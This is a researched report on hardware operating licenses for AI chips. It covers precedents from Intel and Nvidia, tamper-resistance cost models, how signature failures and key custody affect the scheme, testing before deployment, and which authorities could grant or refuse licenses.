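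Its main problem seems to have been commercial. Critics objected to paying extra to turn on circuits already in a processor they had bought. An earlier Intel program, which sold activation codes for extra features on a desktop processor, met the same objection and, according to TechRadar, ended quickly. AI companies might object even more strongly to a license that controlled the whole chip. A government could require them to accept it, but a chipmaker that imposed it alone would risk losing them to a competitor.

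The end of On Demand should not turn off features that customers have already unlocked, because the one-time licenses are stored in the processors. But if the authorizer of an operating license closed, every chip would stop once its licenses ran out, so buyers would have good reason to ask who would take over.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021, Nvidia partially throttled a mass-market product. People were buying its graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earned coins by making enormous numbers of guesses with a fixed mathematical procedure, and the number of guesses per second is called the hash rate. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that Nvidia would cut the hash rate of its new RTX 3060 card by about 50% so that more cards would go to gamers. Nvidia also introduced separate cards for miners, so the limit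 helped it divide its market.

The card's driver, the software a computer uses to control it, slowed the card when it detected specific features of the Ethereum procedure. Games and other programs were supposed to run normally. In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that a later driver restored the limit.

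In May, Nvidia extended the limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070*, the firmware on these cards required a minimum driver version, so owners couldn't go back to a driver without the limit. Nvidia confirmed in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Is Halving the Ethereum Hash Rate of New RTX 3080, 3070* that it did not slow down cards customers already owned. This avoided a dispute over taking away performance after a sale, but it left the older cards unrestricted.

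Miners found ways around the limit. It then lost most of its purpose on September 15, 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining, as Shacknews' *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs* explains. Nvidia soon removed the limit with a new driver. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports a test of an RTX 3080 Ti on a related cryptocurrency with an almost identical mining procedure. The new driver raised the card's hash rate from 75 million to over 103 million guesses a second, so the old driver had slowed it by about 27% in that test, well short of the announced 50%.

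Petrie thinks an operating license would probably be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limit, because the chip wouldn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. This argument is strong for a license that shuts the chip down completely, but it doesn't apply to a throttle that slows only AI training. Such a throttle would be harder to build than Nvidia's limit, because an AI developer can rewrite a training program in many ways and still get a useful model. Ethereum miners all had to use the same procedure, since the network would reject any other result.

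### Commercial locks and state attackers

Intel On Demand shows that a large manufacturer can issue licenses for individual processors, have the hardware check them, and meter the features they unlock. Nvidia's limit shows that a selective throttle can be added to a popular product and strengthened within months. Neither required owners to keep renewing permission to use the whole chip, so they are stronger evidence that the parts of the scheme are feasible than that the complete scheme is.

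They provide even less evidence about whether a lock would hold against a state. On Demand's customers were mostly businesses that relied on their suppliers for repairs and support. A company that could legally buy a feature had little reason to risk a lawsuit or a broken server to get it for free, so even a weak lock might go unbroken for years.

The mining limit faced more determined opponents, but it protected a cheap product, and Nvidia had little reason to spend heavily on security. If the limit failed, Nvidia would still sell its cards, though some gamers would find it harder to buy one. The limit's failure therefore doesn't prove that a manufacturer couldn't build a much more secure one for an expensive AI chip.

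A state would also gain far more from defeating the lock. At Baker and colleagues' price of $2 an hour, 10,000 chips provide about $175 million of computing a year. If the lock held them to 10% speed, defeating it would recover nearly $160 million of that. A government could justify spending tens of millions of dollars on the attack for the computing alone, and much more if it expected a military advantage. It could also work in secret and sacrifice hundreds of chips to learn how to unlock the rest, which few miners or server customers could afford.

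## Protecting the lock from tampering

How strong the lock has to be depends on who holds the chips and what they would lose if caught tampering. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings in their 2024 study for CNAS. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still don't want to get caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend even more and, in the definition O'Gara and colleagues quote, are "indifferent to this being discovered".

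### Who attacks, and how many chips

A cloud company that depends on its chipmaker for repairs and future deliveries is probably a minimal adversary. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious about AI developers under domestic regulation and treat them as covert adversaries. They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. Even so, a company has to worry about whistleblowers and inspections, so it might alter only a few chips and report them lost. A government secretly breaking a treaty could use hundreds of specialists, and one that had openly abandoned the treaty could use thousands.

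A chip can move between settings. Once smugglers have taken it out of inspectors' reach, its new owner, even an ordinary company, has little to fear from discovery. A lock meant to stop smuggling therefore has to work in the open setting, though perhaps against an attacker less capable than a state.

Covert attackers are easier to deter. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, borrows a rule from cryptography. Cheating doesn't pay if

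chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, and inspectors take apart 30 chosen at random. If the owner has altered 1,000 chips, the chance that the inspectors find at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the owner has altered only ten, the chance is about 3%. A lock that only shows signs of tampering can therefore keep an owner who wants to avoid detection from unlocking chips in bulk, even if a skilled engineer could defeat it. The same lock fails against someone who attacks it openly, because that attacker loses almost nothing by getting caught.

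The number of chips matters because some attacks are expensive only the first time. The cost of unlocking N chips is roughly

F + N × (P + m) / s

where F is the cost of finding a weakness, P is the price of a chip, m is the cost of altering it, and s is the share of chips that survive. Suppose the research costs $50 million and each chip costs $30,000, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100. A flaw in firmware that all the chips share might cost almost nothing to exploit again and ruin no chips. A physical alteration might cost $5,000 per chip and ruin half of them.

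| Chips unlocked | Flaw in shared firmware | Physical alteration of each chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.03 million | $50.07 million |
| 10,000 | $350 million | $750 million |

For one chip, the two attacks cost nearly the same. For 10,000 chips, the lock adds $50 million to the cost of the first attack and $450 million to the cost of the second, on top of the $300 million needed to buy the chips. Rohlf (2024), who is skeptical of such schemes, argues that the cost of an attack must grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. Giving each chip its own secret is one way to achieve this, because extracting one chip's secret doesn't unlock the others.

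Physically altering chips also takes time. If each chip took eight hours on a specialized machine, 10,000 chips would take one machine more than nine years, or ten machines 11 months, running continuously. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit thousands of chips one by one. Petrie and Aarne think a state might develop a systematic process for this, and that the cost per chip is hard to estimate. Until someone measures that cost, it is safer to assume that a state might develop such a process.

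### One lock or thousands

Petrie's 2024 firmware lock resists tampering by using security features that many chips already have. His 2025 embedded lock instead needs a new chip with thousands of small locks, which he calls security blocks.

| | Firmware lock (2024) | Embedded blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip needs | Secure boot, rollback protection and protected memory (or a new request at every start) | New circuits spread across the chip |
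| Development time | Three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version | Probably one to four years to reach leading chip designs |
| Chips already sold | Possible through an update | Not possible |
| License checks to defeat | One | Thousands |
| Repairs after sale | Firmware update | Mostly impossible |

Petrie hoped that manufacturers could introduce the firmware lock within a year. He rated attestation, redundant meters and physical tamper protection as only moderately important for this first version. That is reasonable for minimal adversaries. But in a covert setting, an authorizer would struggle without attestation or tamper evidence, because it would have no other technical way to learn that an owner had interfered with a chip.

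Chips already sold get the lock only if their owners install an update. Petrie suggests that governments require the update, or that owners who refuse it lose their warranty or their favorable treatment when they next apply to import chips. A smuggler who already has the chips can ignore both the requirement and the penalties. The update would therefore mostly reach owners who cooperate, though it would still help if someone later stole or diverted their chips.

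The firmware lock has several single points of failure, including the check that the firmware is genuine. Petrie and Aarne note that electrical faults can make an unprotected chip accept firmware it should reject. Chip designers can add sensors to detect such faults and can repeat the check in separate circuits.

A chip whose minimum firmware version is out of date can install a flawed release even after the manufacturer has fixed the problem. The authorizer can refuse to renew the chip's license until the chip attests that it has raised its minimum. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) also lists the ability to force security updates this way as a benefit. But the update has to arrive before the owner exploits the flaw, because an owner who has already bypassed the lock no longer needs a renewal.

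In the embedded design, each block controls a small part that the chip can't work without, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that directs data. When its allowance runs out, the block stops that part. An attacker has to defeat block after block without damaging the chip. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

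Suppose an attacker can physically bypass any one block 99% of the time but ruins the chip otherwise. The chance of bypassing 1,000 blocks is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one chip in 23,000. If the attacker's success rate rises to 99.99%, the chance is 90%. The blocks therefore offer enormous protection against an unreliable attack and little against a very reliable one.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to defeat each block separately. If all the blocks share a logical flaw, an attacker who finds it may be able to defeat them all, so Petrie recommends building several kinds of block into each chip. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must defeat every block, and in another that defeating a majority is enough. Chipmakers often sell chips with faulty sections switched off, so a chip might still do useful work with only some of its blocks defeated. The blocks should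 therefore control paths that every job needs, and auditors should check the layout for paths that no block controls.

### How much of the chip the blocks would use

Petrie bases his estimate on a published circuit that handles elliptic-curve signatures with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

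(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

The arithmetic is right, although a share of transistors is only a rough guide to area, because wiring also takes space. Ansari calls the budget "tight" once designers add fault detectors and defenses against side channels, which are clues, such as power use, that can reveal a secret inside a chip. Fault detectors seem necessary. Side-channel defenses matter less for Petrie's main design, whose blocks check signatures with a public key and have no secret to reveal, but they would matter for his alternative blocks that store secret keys. Even if every block were five times as large, 10,000 of them would use 2.5% of the transistors. Fitting them into a crowded layout without slowing the chip may be harder than finding the space.

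Petrie gives two figures for the number of blocks per chip. He uses 10,000 to estimate the area but says 1,000 when counting past licenses, although his total of 36 trillion licenses is consistent only with 10,000. With 1,000 blocks, the lock would use only 0.05% of the transistors, but an attacker would have a tenth as many blocks to defeat.

In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches, including Petrie's, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Nobody yet knows from experience how much the blocks would slow a chip, how often they would fail, or whether they would resist a laboratory attack.

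New security hardware would also take years to matter. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started now, the new chips would displace the old ones between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. A firmware lock could cover part of that period. When the new hardware arrived, the authorizer could keep its approval process but would have to replace its license format and delivery system, because Petrie's embedded design needs a separate license for each block. In 2024, Petrie expected the later hardware to use identical licenses, which would make the change easy.

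### The security record of existing chips

Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips: a mixed record, poor security practices, pressure to put performance first, untrusted suppliers, owners who control the chip's surroundings, and the difficulty of fixing hardware after manufacture.

Security hardware from major companies has failed before. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component certified to a high level. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had failures in secure boot. Intel reported that, in 2024 alone, people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's hardware for protecting data and confirming that a computer is running genuine software. The count may be high partly because people searched thoroughly, but it also shows that many mistakes reach finished products.

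Some products have become harder to tamper with. People used to bypass the iPhone's software restrictions routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years. Rohlf accepts that Apple's security hardware has held up well but expects attackers to invest far more in defeating export controls than in unlocking phones. His objection is strongest when the attacker is a state. A lock as good as a current iPhone's might well be enough to stop a small smuggling ring.

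Current AI chips aren't secure enough to protect a lock from tampering. According to CNAS, the H100's security features can't protect against people with physical access to the chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that trusted execution environments in general rely on an honest manufacturer and on nobody physically attacking the hardware. A firmware lock on existing chips would inherit these weaknesses. Embedded blocks should resist a hostile owner better, but that expectation is based on analysis, not tests.

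Better security practices would help both designs. Baker and colleagues' interviewees said that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. At the time, Nvidia had no bug bounty program to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and companies that had one rarely offered more than $100,000. Since 10,000 unlocked chips provide about $175 million of computing a year, somebody who found a way to unlock them could probably sell it for much more elsewhere. Experts also favor using a separate part of the chip only for security, since a simpler circuit is easier to check. Embedded blocks are separate in this way, but a firmware lock would probably share a processor with other tasks.

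Neither design removes the need to trust the supply chain. Ansari thinks a state's most serious option is to have someone insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which could affect an entire production run. Petrie would have auditors examine the final design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare them with it. If every chip has the same weakness, auditors can find it by examining just one, provided they recognize it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique provides enough protection and recommends several layers.

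A firmware lock is easier to fix after manufacture than a hardware lock. A manufacturer can correct many firmware flaws remotely, but it can't change the circuits of a chip in a customer's data center. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Seals, sensors and enclosures

Physical protection can strengthen either lock. Besides tamper-evident packaging, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes packaging that responds to tampering automatically, for example by erasing secrets or destroying the chip. The responsive kind is probably harder to build, partly because it may need a battery and a self-destruct mechanism.

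Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing AI hardware, by analogy with nuclear inspections. That standard makes sense for a treaty whose members admit inspectors and want to appear compliant, but not for a lock meant to disable smuggled chips, since nobody will inspect those chips for tampering. Petrie and Aarne would require a self-disabling enclosure wherever a chip has to keep obeying rules after its owner openly rejects them.

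To protect a license check, the enclosure has to respond to tampering by permanently disabling the chip before the attacker reaches the check. Erasing secrets keeps a thief from reading confidential data, but it wouldn't stop someone who had physically bypassed Petrie's main security blocks, because those blocks contain no secrets.

Small devices of this kind already exist. As of April 2025, four cryptographic devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

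AI chips are harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry through the protective barrier, and fast data cables have to cross it too. Enclosing a whole rack would be easier than enclosing each chip. But technicians couldn't open the enclosure to replace a broken part, and an attacker who got through it would reach all the chips inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working after a few failures.

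A false alarm could also destroy a chip. If each of 10,000 enclosures had a one-in-1,000 chance of this per year, the data center would lose about ten chips a year, worth $300,000 in total. That is only 0.1% of the value of all the chips, but each loss could also interrupt a large training job. If the chance were one in 100, the data center would lose about two chips a week. In a covert setting, that risk may not be worth taking if inspectors can rely on seals and cameras.

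Researchers have reported ways around some Cold War seals, but a covert owner would find it much harder to defeat thousands of seals unnoticed than to defeat one. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, recommends guards, access controls and inspections so that seals and signing keys are never the only defense.

### When a signature method fails

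A mathematical attack could defeat the lock without anyone opening a chip. If someone learned to forge the authorizer's signatures, ten thousand blocks that all used the same signature method would protect the chip no better than one. In the cost formula, the cost of altering each chip would fall to almost nothing, and no chips would be ruined.

If someone found a way to forge licenses, no update could repair the embedded blocks, because their key and signature method are fixed in the circuit. Honest owners might not notice, since their licenses would still work, but the authorizer could no longer block anyone who had the forgery technique.

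The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026, make this risk harder to dismiss. Their joint statement shows that researchers can find new weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and an AI chip designed today may still be running in the mid-2030s. The statement named no algorithms, so it does not show that anyone can forge operating licenses or that elliptic-curve signatures, which Petrie's main design uses, are broken.

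An update can give a firmware lock a new key and signature method. However, the first stage of secure boot, which uses its own signature method to recognize genuine firmware, is often stored in permanent memory and cannot be updated. An attacker who broke that method could install firmware that does not check for a license. Designers should therefore use a post-quantum signature method for secure boot as well as for licenses.

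For embedded blocks, Petrie recommends mixing methods. Suppose a chip has four groups of 2,500 blocks, each group uses a different method, and every job needs all four groups. Breaking one method would free 2,500 blocks and leave the other 7,500 in force. This works only if the chip requires all four signatures. If it accepted any one of them, each added method would give attackers another way in.

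Post-quantum signatures would make Petrie's transistor budget harder to meet. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Storing it in ordinary memory, at six transistors per bit, would take about 116,000 transistors, nearly three times Petrie's budget for an entire block. Engineers might avoid this by processing the signature in pieces. If they couldn't, the extra memory alone would raise the share for 10,000 blocks from 0.5% to about 2%.

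Petrie also sketches a block that uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer, and each license must reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper might know half the bits. Petrie reasons that the eavesdropper would then have to guess 25 bits, which would take about a year at one guess per second. But the number of unknown bits varies between requests, and those with few unknown bits are far easier to guess. If each guess faces a new request, the average chance of success is (3/4)⁵⁰, so the eavesdropper would need about 1.8 million guesses, or 20 days. Doubling the secret to 20,000 bits would raise this to about 500 years, because the same 100 licenses would reveal only a quarter of the bits.

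A new chip could also combine the two locks. Embedded blocks would make physical attacks expensive, and a firmware check with a replaceable signature method would provide a second barrier if someone broke the mathematics behind the blocks.

### Tests to pass before relying on a lock

Existing standards provide a starting point. CNAS mentions FIPS 140-3, which has four levels of security for cryptographic hardware, and two projects of the Open Compute Project, an industry group: S.A.F.E., for reviewing the security of data center equipment, and Caliptra, an open specification for protecting chips. But a certificate isn't enough by itself, as the failure of Intel's certified module shows. Before anyone relies on a lock, it should also pass tests designed for licensing:

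1. **A defined attacker.** The designers state the setting, the attacker's budget and the number of chips to protect. Petrie's main target for the embedded lock is a secret $1 billion project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That is $100,000 per chip, so the lock fails if testers show that a project of that size could unlock them for less, including the cost of research.

2. **Attack by outsiders.** Testers with no ties to the manufacturer receive the full design and enough chips to destroy some. Petrie recommends independent testing because manufacturers have an interest in keeping costs and disruption low. A public prize, which CNAS also proposes, would attract people whom the manufacturer wouldn't think to hire.

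3. **Repetition.** If the testers unlock one chip, they try the same attack on a larger batch and record the time, the cost and the share of chips they ruin. This replaces the guesses in the cost formula with measurements.

4. **No useful work without a license.** Testers check whether an unlicensed chip can do more than the rules allow, including when some of its license checks have failed. They repeat this with many kinds of software, because a job might avoid the parts of the chip that the lock controls.

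5. **An emergency replacement.** The manufacturer and authorizer practice correcting a firmware flaw and replacing a signature method on working chips, including chips in isolated data centers. For anything they can't replace, they show that another barrier would still hold.

6. **Genuine chips.** Auditors take apart randomly chosen chips from each production run and compare them with the approved design. For a treaty, each side chooses its own samples.

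7. **Few false stops.** The lock runs on ordinary workloads long enough to measure how often it stops a licensed chip by mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 chips a year, testers need about 3,000 chip-years without a single false stop, which they could get by running 6,000 chips for six months.

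## Deciding who can grant or refuse permission

Even if a lock passes all these tests, whoever holds the signing keys controls it. The holder could be the chip's manufacturer, a national regulator, the government of the country where the chip operates, or a group of states. Each has different reasons to wrongly grant or refuse a license.

### Four possible authorizers

The manufacturer could start granting or refusing permission soonest, because it already has servers that deliver software to its customers and a record of every chip it has made. But it could lose future sales by refusing a customer, and Petrie cites the bad publicity from refusals as a reason not to let manufacturers decide. A manufacturer might also be too strict, for instance with a customer that had begun designing competing chips. Because it answers mainly to its shareholders, a customer who thought a refusal unfair might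 be able to challenge it only under a sales contract.

Even if a regulator signs the licenses, the manufacturer can still bypass a firmware lock because it holds the key that signs firmware. Anyone with that key can sign a version without the license check. Petrie warns that an attacker could steal the key or get an employee to add a hidden weakness. The chip could instead require several parties to sign each update. In Petrie and Aarne's version, the device installs an update only if it has valid signatures from enough different approved signers. If the regulator's signature is required, the manufacturer can't remove the lock alone.

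A national regulator has no commercial interest in chip sales, and it can compare license applications with export records and inspection reports. In an emergency, it could stop renewals the same day. Courts and legislators can hold it to account, though mostly on behalf of people in its own country. Its conflicts of interest are political. Ansari warns that established AI companies could capture the regulator, and that central control over computing could suppress academic and open-source research. An American agency that licensed every Nvidia chip could also halt a data center in Malaysia during a trade dispute. Ansari calls this a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will find unacceptable.

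Aarne and Petrie also consider licenses from the government of the place where the chip operates. For the company in Malaysia, that would be the Malaysian government, which can easily send inspectors and answers to many of the people whose services would stop. But it may care more about the data center's jobs than about another country's export rules, and it would probably not refuse licenses to its own secret project. It could also refuse licenses to punish a domestic critic. If the chip is resold to a company in Brazil and accepts only licenses signed with Malaysia's key, it can't use Brazilian licenses until somebody changes the key. Whoever can approve that change has more power over the chip than either government.

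A group of states suits an agreement between rivals better than any single government does, because its members can restrain each other's bias. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an executive council of the United States and China that could expand to include others. A council like this could hold license keys, but it would be slower than a single government. If each of three members independently answers within a day 90% of the time, all three will answer within a day only 73% of the time, although at least two will 97% of the time. Each member could also blame the others for an unpopular refusal, and countries outside the group would depend on decisions they had no say in.

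Researchers have worked out much less about how such a group would operate than about how the chips would work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include offline licensing and four require an authority's approval before training, but the paper compares their technical feasibility and doesn't cover the institutions that would run the system. Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative because nobody has built a prototype. It is still unclear who would choose the signers, how they would manage their keys, and what would happen if one of them didn't respond.

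To prevent smuggling, it is probably most practical for a national regulator to decide who gets licenses and for the manufacturer to deliver them. Rival states would need to share control of licensing, because neither would let the other's regulator have power over its data centers.

### Approval by several key holders

Several holders can approve a license in two ways. Each can sign it separately, and the chip counts the signatures, which also show who approved the license. Or they can split one private key into parts, so that a large enough group can produce a single ordinary signature together. The chip then needs no extra checks, and the group can replace a member without updating the chips by splitting the key again, but everyone has to delete the old parts.

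Petrie suggests that licenses might need signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of them. Suppose there are three keys. Each has an independent 1% chance of being unavailable when the authorizer needs it, and a 1% chance that a thief has it. If a license needs all three signatures, the chance that approval fails is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

A forger would need all three keys, which has a chance of 0.01³, or one in a million. If any two signatures are enough, approval fails only when at least two keys are unavailable:

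3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

The chance that a thief has at least two keys is the same.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop a chip by refusing | Chance that approval fails | Chance that a thief can forge licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | All three holders together | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | Any two holders | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | Any one holder | 3% | 0.0001% |

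With weekly renewals, a 3% failure rate would block approval about once every eight months, and a 0.03% rate about once every 65 years. Stolen keys can do more harm than missing ones, though. A missing key delays renewals until its holder returns, but a thief with enough keys can forge licenses until the authorizer replaces the keys, and perhaps for longer. Even so, requiring two of three keys seems the better starting point, because it can survive either one lost key or one stolen key.

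In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void an election because a trustee lost his part of the key to the results, according to Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Three trustees each held a part, and reading the results required all three. heise online's *WTF* comments that the association seems to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. The association then changed the rule to require only two of the three parts. An association can hold another election, but if a chip permanently required all three signatures, losing one key would disable it for good.

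### When keys fail together

The one-in-a-million figure is correct only if the three keys fail independently. Suppose all three holders keep their keys in the same model of hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing the key. If there is a 0.1% chance that someone finds a flaw exposing every key in that model, the chance of forgery rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Adding more holders who use the same model wouldn't reduce that risk.

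ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses, has had to deal with shared suppliers. It protects the root key, which computers use to check that answers from the internet's address system are genuine. When ICANN replaced its four security modules, it chose units with different manufacture dates and batteries from different production runs, so that one bad batch would not make all four fail.

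All four modules still came from one company, which later decided to stop making them. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root key, explained in *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) that they were the only viable modules with the highest security certification and that they couldn't transfer the private key to another company's device. ICANN generated a new root key that year but had to retire it, then switched to another supplier and generated a replacement, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. A chip authorizer in that position would need to put a new public key on every chip, which Petrie's embedded blocks don't allow.

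The holders' signature methods can also share a mathematical weakness. According to Anthropic, the weaknesses announced in December 2026 had always existed in the underlying mathematics. If the license signatures shared such a flaw, an attacker might forge all three without access to any vault. The holders should therefore use different signature methods as well as different equipment.

Shared politics has a similar effect. Suppose approval requires two of three signatures, but two of the holders are close allies whose keys always become unavailable together. The allies then act as one holder with two votes, so the third holder's vote no longer matters, and the chance that approval fails rises from 0.03% to 1%. Deliberate refusals are even less random, since a state is most likely to refuse in a crisis, when its signature is most valuable.

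### Four limits on authority

The 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees propose several limits on what the people in control can do. Most of these limits were designed for rules that apply to every chip, but they can also restrain an authorizer that licenses chips individually.

Under **approver consensus**, every approver has to sign any new set of rules. The approvers would be major states or blocs, and smaller states could share a seat. Each approver's public key goes into the device during assembly. Requiring unanimity prevents a majority from targeting one member's chips, but it also means a safety rule passes only if the approver least worried about the danger accepts it.

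Aarne and Petrie also consider voting, in which a rule passes with *k* of *n* votes. A major state would need *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block a rule by itself, one more than the *n* − *k* they give. For example, if a rule needs seven of ten votes, a state with three can't stop the other seven from passing it.

The rules expire unless owners install regular updates. Each version might last a month at first, and longer once the firmware is more reliable.

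Under a fallback ruleset, a chip whose license or rules expire returns to a restricted set of permitted uses instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a "bill of rights". A small cluster with a slow external connection might be allowed to run anything, since people who wanted to misuse that much computing power could probably get it elsewhere.

Authorities could irrevocably approve a particular task, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards or running a common scientific simulation. If they approved the most popular models, most chips that only run finished models would need no operating license. The authorizer would have power mainly over owners who develop new models.

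The last two limits protect users because they are hard to reverse, but this also makes mistakes permanent. People may discover years later that an approved model is dangerous. A loophole in the fallback ruleset could last as long as the chip, because nobody can reliably make owners update the ruleset. A state that could grant permanent approval alone could exempt its own forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie expect a fallback ruleset to be very difficult to build into early devices.

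### A state that withholds its signature

Suppose A, B and C are the approvers, and the current rules expire in three months. A refuses to sign the next version unless B shares its AI technology.

Requiring all parties to agree before a licence is renewed is sensible, and so is having licences expire. Together, however, these rules let one party, A, threaten to shut down every chip by withholding its agreement. If A has secretly defeated the lock on its own chips, only the chips of the other parties, B and C, would shut down.

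Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to extend the old rules, and how well it works depends on how many approvers must sign the extension. If one signature is enough, B can sign an extension and ignore the threat. But A could later agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centers, whose chips couldn't detect that a newer version existed. If an extension needs two signatures, A can't block one or secretly sign one by itself. A and C could still do both together, so B would be safe only as long as they didn't become allies.

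Attestation could reveal which version A's chips are running, unless A claimed to have lost some of them. Another remedy is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this to further research.

A fallback ruleset would make A's threat much less harmful. B's hospitals could keep using approved models, and its universities could run small clusters. But B's largest training runs would stop. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject a system that could keep them out of frontier research indefinitely. They also mention the opposite view, that such research affects everyone and should require every major state's consent.

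One suggestion is that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough for an operating license. If those states were A, B and C, A's refusal would not stop B's chips, because B or C could license them. A chip would stop only if all three refused. This is strong protection against abuse, but it makes licensing nearly useless against those states, since B could also license chips that it was using to break the rules.

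A designer could, for example, require one signature for ordinary use and all three for a very large training run. A could then delay B's next model but not shut down B's existing services. However, the chip would have to distinguish the two kinds of work, and Petrie's firmware lock only turns the whole chip on or off.

### Stolen and destroyed keys

Someone who steals enough keys can make licenses for every chip that relies on those keys. Petrie recommends security modules, strict physical access, approval by several parties and separate keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips are divided into 20 equal batches, one stolen key exposes 50,000 of them. Separate keys help only if they are stored in different places, since a thief could take all 20 from a single vault.

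The theft may also go unnoticed, because a forged license looks like a real one. If chips count their licenses, attestation could expose the theft. For example, if a chip reports using license 60 when the authorizer has issued only 44, somebody else is signing licenses. But smugglers won't send in reports or install an update that replaces the stolen key, so forged licenses could keep their chips running for years after the authorizer had regained control of all other chips.

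If every copy of a key is destroyed, no chip that depends on it can get another license, and all of them eventually stop. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several distant places. These backups complicate an agreement between states because each one is another device that contains the key. A government may need to prove to a rival that it has not licensed its missing chips, and Petrie and Aarne note that proving the absence of a signature would probably require evidence from every device that contains the key.

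ICANN's handling of its root key is probably the closest working model for the custody of license keys. Every three months, three to seven trusted engineers from around the world meet at one of two secure sites in the United States to use the key, according to *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020). The signatures they make expire, much as operating licenses do.

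In February 2020, one day before a Root Key Signing Key ceremony, staff found a fault in the mechanism protecting a safe. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) recounts that a locksmith had to drill into the safe, which took two days instead of the expected few hours. The ceremony took place three days late. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported no interruption to the service, and the site had a complete replica in Virginia in case the repair failed.

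The pandemic then kept the key holders from traveling to the April ceremony. Domain Incite reported that without new signatures, checks on internet addresses would have begun to fail in July. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the holders' credentials went to different staff members near the Los Angeles site, the holders took part by video, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three. When ICANN first raised the idea of using credentials without their holders present, Myasoedov (2020) objected that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

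The emergency plan worked, but it would be much riskier for chip licensing. The root key's signatures are not meant to punish anyone, so making them last nine months did little harm. An authorizer that issued nine months of licenses in an emergency could not stop a violator during those months. Handing the holders' credentials to one organization's staff would also remove much of the protection that rival states wanted from separate holders.

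### Wrongful refusals

Ordinary errors will stop chips far more often than stolen keys will. A clerk might enter the wrong identity number, or confuse an honest company with a barred one that has a similar name. Suppose each of 10,000 chips has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a wrongful refusal at each renewal. The chance that at least one is refused is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With weekly renewals, that means about five wrongful refusals a year. Each one may halt a shared training job, as a missed renewal would.

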